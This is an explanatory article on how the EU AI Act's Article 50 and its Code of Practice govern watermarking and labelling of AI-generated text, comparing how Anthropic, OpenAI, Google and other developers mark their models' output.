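The Claude app is an AI system, but the model behind it is not. The European Commission accepts that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. If another company builds a writing app on Claude, that company is the app's provider and must mark its text. Anthropic marks the text anyway because it signed the Code as a provider of both models and systems, as PPC Land pointed out in August. Signing is voluntary for model providers, so the marks in other companies' products seem to come from Anthropic's commitment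 under the Code, not directly from the Act.

The duty covers audio, images, video and text, including text that a person partly wrote. It applies only to content meant for people, and the Commission leaves out several kinds of output:

- source code
- single words, captions and labels
- messages that only other machines will read
- data that an AI system extracts and organises without summarising it
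- the intermediate reasoning of AI agents

The last item suggests that the law doesn't require Anthropic to mark Claude's reasoning.

Providers must make sure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...", so a mark that nobody can check isn't enough.

The marking and detection methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The feasibility condition limits how well a mark has to work, not which outputs need one. The European Commission judges feasibility by what current technology can do, regardless of the company's resources. A provider may take costs into account and doesn't have to use experimental methods. Google had already watermarked Gemini's text for about two years, so Anthropic could hardly have argued that no usable method existed for text. It can still argue that no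 method survives a complete rewrite.

Article 50(2) also exempts systems from the duty to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, or don't substantially change the user's material or its meaning. It separately exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

### What the Code requires for text

The Code exempts "very short text" without defining it, and requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The law firm Freshfields reasonably reads this as exempting text of under 200 tokens.

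The Commission's guidelines exclude outputs much shorter than a 150-token email, such as single words and captions. An email of that length may therefore fall under the Act, even though the Code doesn't clearly require a watermark on it.

A 200-token limit would also be awkward to apply, because the software adds the watermark while Claude is writing, before the answer's length is known. If it started at token 201, a 400-token answer would have only about half the usual number of marked choices.

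The European Commission's Code uses "will" for mandatory measures, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. These are some of the measures that affect text:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens | mandatory |
| Add signed metadata as well if the text is in a PDF, Word or HTML file | mandatory |
| Test the marks before launch and regularly afterwards | mandatory |
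| Forbid users to remove metadata marks | mandatory |
| Apply the watermark in the model itself | encouraged |
| Offer users a button that adds a visible AI label | encouraged |
| Keep a log of outputs to compare texts with | optional |
| Look for signs of AI in text that has lost its mark | optional |

The duty to forbid removal covers only metadata, such as the Content Credential in a PDF. The Code doesn't require Anthropic to stop users from rewriting an answer until the watermark is gone, although Anthropic could ban this in its own terms.

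Another rule bars signatories from offering or promoting tools whose purpose is to get around machine-readable marks. It binds only signatories, so it wouldn't stop an independent developer like Guillaume Meyer, who released a watermark remover in protest.

Following the Code makes supervision simpler, because authorities will mainly check whether a signatory has done what it promised, but it isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

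### Must Anthropic mark proofread text?

The EU AI Act doesn't require Anthropic to mark text that Claude only corrected. The European Commission lists grammar correction, spellchecking and minor stylistic polishing as exempt. The exemption applies even when a general-purpose assistant like Claude, which can also write new text, makes the corrections.

Editing stops being "standard" when it materially changes the meaning, style or intent of a text. The law firm William Fry notes that providers must mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that change a text's meaning, style or structure.

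Stan therefore argued in The Next Web that Claude's mark is applied to exactly the content the law was meant to leave alone, and quoted Ars Technica's description of Anthropic's approach as "nuke it from orbit". The developer James Padolsey has made a similar complaint. A summary on TheNote that cites him says the marking is broader than the legal minimum and does not make distinctions the law was meant to keep. Padolsey has a commercial interest, since he makes an app that removes Claude's recognisable style.

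These critics are right that the law doesn't require the mark, but nothing in Article 50(2) stops a company from marking exempt text. The Commission is also partly responsible for the result. Its guidelines allow marking at the level of the model, and the Code encourages it, but marking at that level can't vary with the task. As Stan explains, it works the same way for a full draft and a corrected comma. The watermarking software uses the key, the previous tokens and the model's probabilities, none of which shows what the user asked for.

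Anthropic could avoid this by having another program read each request and switch the watermark off for proofreading. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as proofreading. A user might ask Claude to fix the grammar and add a conclusion, or paste in three rough sentences and ask for an essay while calling the task proofreading. The Commission says that deciding whether a change is substantial requires assessing each case individually.

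The program would make mistakes. If it left the mark off an essay that Claude had written, Anthropic could be breaking the Act. Marking a letter that Claude had only corrected would break no rule in Article 50(2), so a cautious company will mark both.

Watermarking also comes close to following the exemption without any such program, because a grammar fix usually leaves too little of the watermark to detect. A proofread email gets hardly any watermark and no visible label, contrary to the headline of Stan's article, in which an AI-written article needs no label but a proofread email "gets one".

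### Translations and code

Translation is a better example for the critics. The European Commission lists AI translations as exempt, along with grammar correction, but Anthropic marks them. If someone writes a report in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation therefore carries a detectable mark that the law doesn't require.

Software could fairly easily recognise a translation, because the input and output are in different languages, but leaving translations unmarked would create a loophole. A student could have Claude write an essay in English, then ask for a German version and hand in an unmarked text. The Code requires marks to survive translation where that is technically feasible, so Anthropic has a good reason to mark translations even though it doesn't have to.

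Anthropic also marks more code than the law requires. The Commission excludes source code from Article 50(2), and says this may include comments that are integral to the code. Much of Claude Code's output therefore does not have to be marked, although its ordinary-language explanations to the programmer probably do.

The table compares the law with what the watermark does in texts of similar length.

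| What Claude does | Does the law require a mark? | Likely strength of the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | no | almost none |
| Polishes the wording lightly | no, if the meaning and style stay the same | weak |
| Translates a text | no | fairly strong |
| Writes a program | no | weak, mostly in the comments |
| Rewrites a text in a new style and structure | yes | fairly strong |
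| Summarises a report | yes | fairly strong |
| Writes an article | yes | strong |

The Commission's list of exemptions is only guidance, and a court could read Article 50(2) more strictly. If that happened, a company that already marked everything would not need to change anything.

### Must marking be worldwide?

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope [the marking] by region", and that it will keep looking at other approaches. It doesn't claim that EU law requires marks on text outside the EU.

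A legal argument for marking everywhere is based on Article 2 of the Act, which covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Suppose a company in Texas asks Claude for a product safety leaflet and emails it to customers in France. Anthropic may know that the request came from Texas, but it doesn't know where people will read the leaflet. If it marked only output requested from the EU, the French customers would receive an unmarked leaflet.

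This shows why unmarked answers would still reach the EU under a regional limit, but it doesn't prove that every answer needs a mark. The rule about output used in the EU matters most for companies that don't offer their systems there. Anthropic offers Claude in the EU, so the Act binds it anyway. It remains unclear which of Claude's answers the duty covers.

Article 50(2) refers to "the outputs of the AI system" and mentions no region. Read literally, that includes an answer Claude wrote for a user in Japan that nobody in Europe will ever see. But the Act as a whole regulates the sale and use of AI in the EU. The European Commission says in its guidelines that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use of output in the EU shouldn't by itself bring a foreign company under these duties if it doesn't offer its system there. Anthropic does offer Claude in the EU, so this exception doesn't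 apply to it, and the guidelines don't cover a case like the Japanese one. A narrower reading that excludes such answers seems more likely to be right, since the literal one would apply an EU rule to conversations with no connection to the EU, but no court has settled the question.

Even on the narrower reading, Anthropic would have to work out which answers might reach the EU, and a user's apparent location is unreliable evidence of that. People can hide their location with a VPN. An American company's server may send requests to Claude on behalf of users in Madrid, and Anthropic sees only the server. Anthropic could rely on billing addresses, or ask business customers whether they serve people in the EU, but some unmarked text would still reach people there. The "technically feasible" clause might not excuse this, because it concerns the quality of the marks, not whether a text has one.

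Makers of physical goods often follow different rules in different regions, so selling in the EU doesn't automatically commit a company to EU rules everywhere. A drug company, for example, can put one leaflet in the packs it sells in Germany and another in those it exports to Brazil. The comparison is weaker for text, which anyone can send from Brazil to Germany in a second. Most packs of tablets stay in the country where the company sold them, and customs officers can stop the others.

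Worldwide marking is therefore best understood as Anthropic's choice. A worldwide system is simpler to run than a regional one and removes the risk that unmarked text will turn up in the EU. Anthropic could have limited the watermark to accounts and business customers with a clear link to the EU and accepted some of that risk.

### A rule "written in Brussels"

Etzioni, the computer scientist who objected in August that users couldn't opt out, also noted in GeekWire that the rule "was written in Brussels". People in the United States, India or Japan had no vote on it, yet it now affects text they write with Claude for readers in their own country. Lawyers often call this the Brussels effect, in which companies apply an EU rule everywhere because one version of a product is easier to manage than two.

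People outside the EU also get fewer of the rule's safeguards, because Anthropic's list of who can use the detector leaves out civil society groups there.

Edwards, writing for CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, suggests that Anthropic's marks may also meet the company's duties under a similar California act, which came into force on the same day as the EU rules. But as passed in 2024, that act covers only images, video and audio, so it could help explain the credentials in Claude's files but not the watermark in its text.

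Mowshowitz's general defence of watermarking is one reply to the worry about Brussels. If marking has almost no downside and gives readers useful information, it benefits readers in Canada as much as readers in France.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks the watermark does harm, but it doesn't address who should decide. A person could welcome the rule from their own parliament and still object to getting it from a foreign one. Some of that objection should be directed at Anthropic, since it chose to apply the rule worldwide.

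### When a publisher must add a visible label

Article 50(4) covers labels that readers can see. It applies to deployers, such as newspapers and companies, when they publish AI text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments that people may debate. Its examples include a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council decision and a weather institute's storm warning on social media.

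Many texts fall outside the rule. A fantasy novel written by AI needs no label, and neither does an advertisement, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A consultant's advice to a client needs none either, because the consultant hasn't published it.

A text on a matter of public interest also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. A spellcheck or a quick approval isn't enough. The publisher should also make public who is responsible and how to contact them. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the publisher loses the exception. Stan describes the exception as letting a wholly AI-written article appear unlabelled as long as a named human signs it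 off, which makes the condition sound easier to meet than it is.

The duties to mark and to label can therefore apply to different texts:

| Text | Must the AI provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written article on a town council, fact-checked by a responsible editor | yes | no |
| The same article, published without review | yes | yes |
| AI-written fantasy novel | yes | no |
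| AI-written homework | yes | no |
| A reporter's article on politics, translated by AI and published without review | no | probably |

A student who uses Claude to write a homework essay doesn't have to label it, because the Act's duties on deployers don't cover purely personal use. Anthropic, as the provider, still has to include a mark in the text.

Whether the translated article needs a label is less certain. Article 50(2)'s exemption for standard editing has no equivalent in Article 50(4). The Commission also lists a reviewed translation among the texts that need no label because a human has reviewed them, which suggests that an unreviewed translation may need one. If so, the newspaper would have to tell readers that AI was involved in a text that Anthropic had no duty to mark.

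Stan sees a contradiction in marking a corrected email but letting an AI-written article appear without a label, but the two rules have different aims. The watermark records that an AI system processed the text. The label warns readers when AI wrote or changed something important and nobody has taken responsibility for checking it. Readers therefore can't rely on the label to learn whether AI wrote a reviewed article.

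### What firms building on Claude must check

A firm that builds on Claude first needs to know whether it is a provider, a deployer or both. For example, a company is both if it sells an AI news service built on Claude and also publishes articles with it.

A provider that relies on Claude's watermark has to check whether the watermark survives in its product. The product might use an older model with a changed temperature setting, or send Claude's draft to a second model for rewriting, which could remove the watermark.

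If an app receives plain text from Claude and turns it into a PDF, the PDF won't have a Content Credential from Anthropic, because Claude didn't create the file. A firm that has signed the Code would have to add signed metadata itself. Other firms can use a different method but would have to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

The European Commission's Code allows a firm to rely on tests run by its model's supplier. Without published error rates for Claude's watermark, a firm that uses Claude may have to ask Anthropic for test results or run its own.

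Some products need no mark. A system that writes maintenance instructions for a factory may be exempt, but only if the text is strictly technical, no one beyond a limited group of staff will see it, and the company has safeguards to keep it inside the organisation. Claude will watermark the instructions anyway, so the exemption mainly means that the company doesn't have to test the marks or provide a detector.

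The watermark doesn't meet a firm's other transparency duties either. Under Article 50(1), the provider of a customer-service chatbot must design it to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. People can't see the watermark, so it doesn't inform them. This duty applied to all chatbots from 2 August, with no transition period for older ones.

Firms that publish text written with Claude should check which topics they cover and how they review the text. Barnes & Thornburg advise paying particular attention to public reports, commentary and thought leadership that touch on consumer safety, public health, or financial and economic developments. Records of who checked a text and what they changed would help a firm show that it really reviewed the text. The same applies to firms outside the EU that direct their text at readers there. A text that AI wrote in July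 2026 still needs a label if the firm publishes it on or after 2 August without review.

### Penalties and enforcers

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

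These fines are maximums. According to the European Commission, authorities should consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how much the company cooperated. They may also reduce a fine if the company followed the Code.

The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so it supervises the Claude app. A national market surveillance authority supervises a writing app that another company has built on Claude. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions, which face lower fines, of up to €750,000.

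The authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A user's complaint about a watermark in a translation would probably fail, because Article 50(2) doesn't prohibit extra marks. A journalist who found that long articles by a new Claude model had no watermark would have a much better case.

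## Whether other AI companies mark text too

EU law requires Claude's rivals to mark text too, but users who dislike the watermark still have alternatives. Under the plan OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT's text has no watermark by default outside the EU. Anyone can also download a model and run it without a watermark.

In August, some critics expected the watermark to drive people to other companies' models, and 凤凰网 said in a headline that Claude users were cancelling and considering Chinese models. Mowshowitz replied that people wouldn't be able to switch to ChatGPT, because "they will have marks too". Anthropic wrote that several other major AI providers were making the same change.

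### The watermark OpenAI didn't use

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's watermark years before Anthropic marked Claude's text. Aaronson writes that the company's leaders decided against using it mostly because they worried that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor that didn't watermark.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the decision in August 2024, using OpenAI's internal documents. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the main figures, from two surveys in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users believed such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

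The two results don't conflict. The first survey covered the general public, who would mostly benefit from being able to check other people's text, while the second covered the people whose own text OpenAI would have marked.

OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to competition. According to BTW Media, the company said people could easily get around the watermark, and that marking might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing tool.

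### Why no company wanted to go first

The survey question about a rival describes a collective-action problem. Suppose two similar AI companies each gain 2 points from public trust for every company that marks its text. A company that marks alone also loses 10 points' worth of customers to the other. (The numbers are invented.) The table shows one company's result:

| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
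|---|---|---|
| Company marks | 4 | −8 |
| Company doesn't mark | 12 | 0 |

The company gets more by not marking, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither marks and each gets 0 instead of the 4 it would get if both marked.

A shared legal duty changes the bottom row. If not marking brings a fine worth 20 points, the 12 becomes −8 and the 0 becomes −20, so marking is better in both columns. This works only where the law applies and companies expect the authorities to enforce it. Aaronson hoped California would solve the problem, but its law left out text.

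Google watermarked text before Anthropic did, with no such law requiring it. In 2024, Google DeepMind extended SynthID to text from the Gemini app and website, and The Decoder reported that it was also releasing the method as open source. Perhaps one reason this caused no outcry like the one over Claude is that hardly anyone outside Google could check Gemini's text. Users have little reason to leave over a watermark that no teacher or client can detect, so OpenAI's leaders may have had more to fear from a public detector than from the watermark itself.

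### Who has signed the Code

The Code had about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers, which covers marking, and 219 had signed the section for deployers. This means 56 had signed both.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have signed the provider section, as Anthropic has. Amazon, Apple, xAI (which makes the Grok chatbot) and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot haven't. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, has signed both sections.

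The total is a poor guide to how much AI text carries a mark. About half of the July signatories were small or recent companies, and the provider list includes Barcelona's provincial council and Lufthansa. Some of the AI developers on it, such as Black Forest Labs, make images rather than text.

According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company can't sign up to only part of a section. It can withdraw later, but it then loses the benefits of signing.

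### OpenAI: EU users first

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) appeared on 5 October, about five weeks after the first marked Claude model. The company described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and announced a phased approach. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, sets out the details:

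- **ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:** text for eligible users in the EU, on every plan, would get the watermark "over the coming weeks".
- **The API:** customers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off unless they do.
- **Cloud services:** OpenAI was working with partners that sell access to its models, also with a target of the coming weeks.

OpenAI hasn't named the API models or explained what makes a ChatGPT answer eligible. It said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" so that it could learn from real use first.

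Anthropic said it marked text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI evidently thinks it can do so in its own apps, at least well enough to start, and in the API it leaves the decision to the customer. However, unmarked answers from outside the EU can still reach readers there.

OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, which also puts a statistical signal in the choice of words. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published detection rates. With a target of 1% false positives, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were substantially lower for mathematics, and detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI says textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison.

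The switch in the API also lets a customer send the same requests to the same model with the watermark on and off, and compare the quality of the answers. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on Claude.

### Google: Gemini's text, with few details

Google marks text from the Gemini API as well as the Gemini app. According to the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, it also marks text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of its developer tools. Google hasn't announced any regional limit, so its marking appears to be worldwide.

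Google doesn't publish when it began marking each model. One developer asked whether the watermark also covers Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and whether it works when the model returns structured data. Google later replied only that it applies SynthID "across multiple modalities of Google models". A firm that builds on Gemini therefore has less information for its compliance file than one that builds on Claude, because Anthropic lists the marked models by name.

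Google signed the Code on 24 July with reservations. Massin (2026) warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that more regulation could hurt Europe's competitiveness while the technology was still developing, and that too many overlapping labels could confuse people.

### Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the companies that didn't sign

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a text watermark of its own. An older Microsoft help page describes optional watermarks for images, video and audio in Microsoft 365, and doesn't mention text. But text from Microsoft's services can carry another company's watermark, because Anthropic marks Claude's output in Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, which may get textGrain through OpenAI's work with its cloud partners.

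Meta has now signed the transparency Code, even though in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models, arguing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The French developer Mistral has signed the transparency Code too. Neither company appears to have published which models' text it marks, or where.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the 2025 code and hasn't signed this one at all. Like DeepSeek and Alibaba, it doesn't appear to have announced a text watermark. These companies may be using another method or preparing one, but they have given the public no way to tell.

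| Company | Signed the provider section | Text watermark, early December 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | 19 listed models | worldwide |
| Google | yes | Gemini app and API, AI Studio, Antigravity; no list of models | no regional limit announced |
| OpenAI | yes | ChatGPT and Codex, announced in October; some API models if the customer turns it on | apps in the EU, API worldwide |
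| Microsoft | yes | none of its own announced | – |
| Meta | yes | none announced | – |
| Mistral | yes | none announced | – |
| xAI | no | none announced | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | no | none announced | – |

### Who met the December deadline

The Commission's list shows which companies signed the Code, but not which had finished marking their older systems by the 2 December deadline. Of these companies, only Anthropic shows on its public pages, model by model, that it had added the watermark.

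Google probably had marking in place long before the deadline. But the Act also requires marks to be detectable, and Google had no public tool for checking Gemini's text. It may give regulators and other experts private access to one.

OpenAI's promise of a rollout over the coming weeks fit the eight weeks between its announcement and the deadline, but the company doesn't appear to have confirmed that it finished. Its help page on image and audio marks still described marking text as a goal (OpenAI). It is also unclear how far the transition period covered new models that OpenAI added to ChatGPT after 2 August, the date Anthropic treated as a cut-off for each new model.

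Too little public information is available to judge whether Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers mark their text. A company could have met the deadline without saying so, since the Act doesn't require a public announcement. Outsiders also can't simply test the text for a watermark without the company's key.

### Where someone leaving Claude would end up

If a novelist in Chicago cancels Claude because of the watermark and switches to Gemini, Google will watermark her text too. Her text won't be watermarked if she switches to ChatGPT, under OpenAI's current plan. A novelist in Paris who switches to ChatGPT should have his text watermarked once the rollout reaches his account.

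Mowshowitz was therefore right about ChatGPT in the EU but wrong, so far, about the rest of the world. Information Age also reported in August that both Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to apply their marks worldwide. The critics were right that Claude has an unmarked rival, although there is little sign that many customers have left for one.

A business that moves its writing app from Claude's API to OpenAI's can leave the watermark off. But if it offers the app in the EU, it is the app's provider and must mark the text some other way, so it would gain only a choice of method there. An American business with no European users could avoid marking altogether.

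The legal duty has therefore solved OpenAI's old problem only in the EU. Elsewhere, a company that marks text by default can still lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's decision to limit ChatGPT's watermark to the EU fits that incentive.

### Models that people run themselves

Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers have published models that anyone can download. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate the probability of each next token. A separate program then uses those probabilities to pick the token, and a watermark like Claude's works in that step.

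Whoever runs the model chooses the program. If Alibaba supplied a program with a built-in watermark, a user could switch the watermark off or run the same weights with a different program. Models can learn a watermark from marked text, so a developer could instead try to train it into the weights, but a user might weaken it by training the model further.

These models no longer need a data centre. In November 2026, Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on a laptop.

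A firm in Lyon that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model must still mark its text because, as Conventus Law points out, the legal duty doesn't depend on what a system is built on or how capable it is. The firm could use Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text with its own key. It would then have to arrange a way to detect the mark, since neither Google nor the model's developer could find one made with that key.

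A student who runs the same model on a laptop to write an essay isn't offering a system to anyone, so probably nobody has a duty to mark that essay. Mowshowitz notes that the rules have no minimum size and that the EU could in theory pursue even tiny open models without a watermark, though he doesn't expect it to.

People can also use downloaded models to remove the watermarks from Claude's and Gemini's text. Aaronson lists paraphrasing with an open model among the simple ways to do this. Someone who does this still uses Claude for the difficult part of the work, and the second model only has to reword the result.

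### One detector per company

OpenAI's text detector finds only OpenAI's watermark, and Anthropic's finds only Claude's. A newspaper checking whether any of the major models wrote a press release would have to get access to each company's detector and run the text through all of them.

Checking a text against more detectors also raises the chance of a false match. If ten companies each had a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, nearly 10% of unmarked texts would match at least one. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1,000. A typical marked text would then have to be about three-quarters longer to reach the cut-off.

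Such checks should become easier after 2 February 2027, which the law firm Paul, Weiss gives as the deadline for making companies' detectors work together. The Commission planned two task forces for signatories, starting in September 2026, to share good practice and improve the technology.

Google has begun to build a shared system for marking media other than text. Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in developing interoperable tools with SynthID, and OpenAI puts SynthID watermarks in its images and audio. For text, however, OpenAI chose textGrain, which it plans to release as open source so that other companies could adopt it. As of early December, no group of major developers appears to have announced a shared detector for text.
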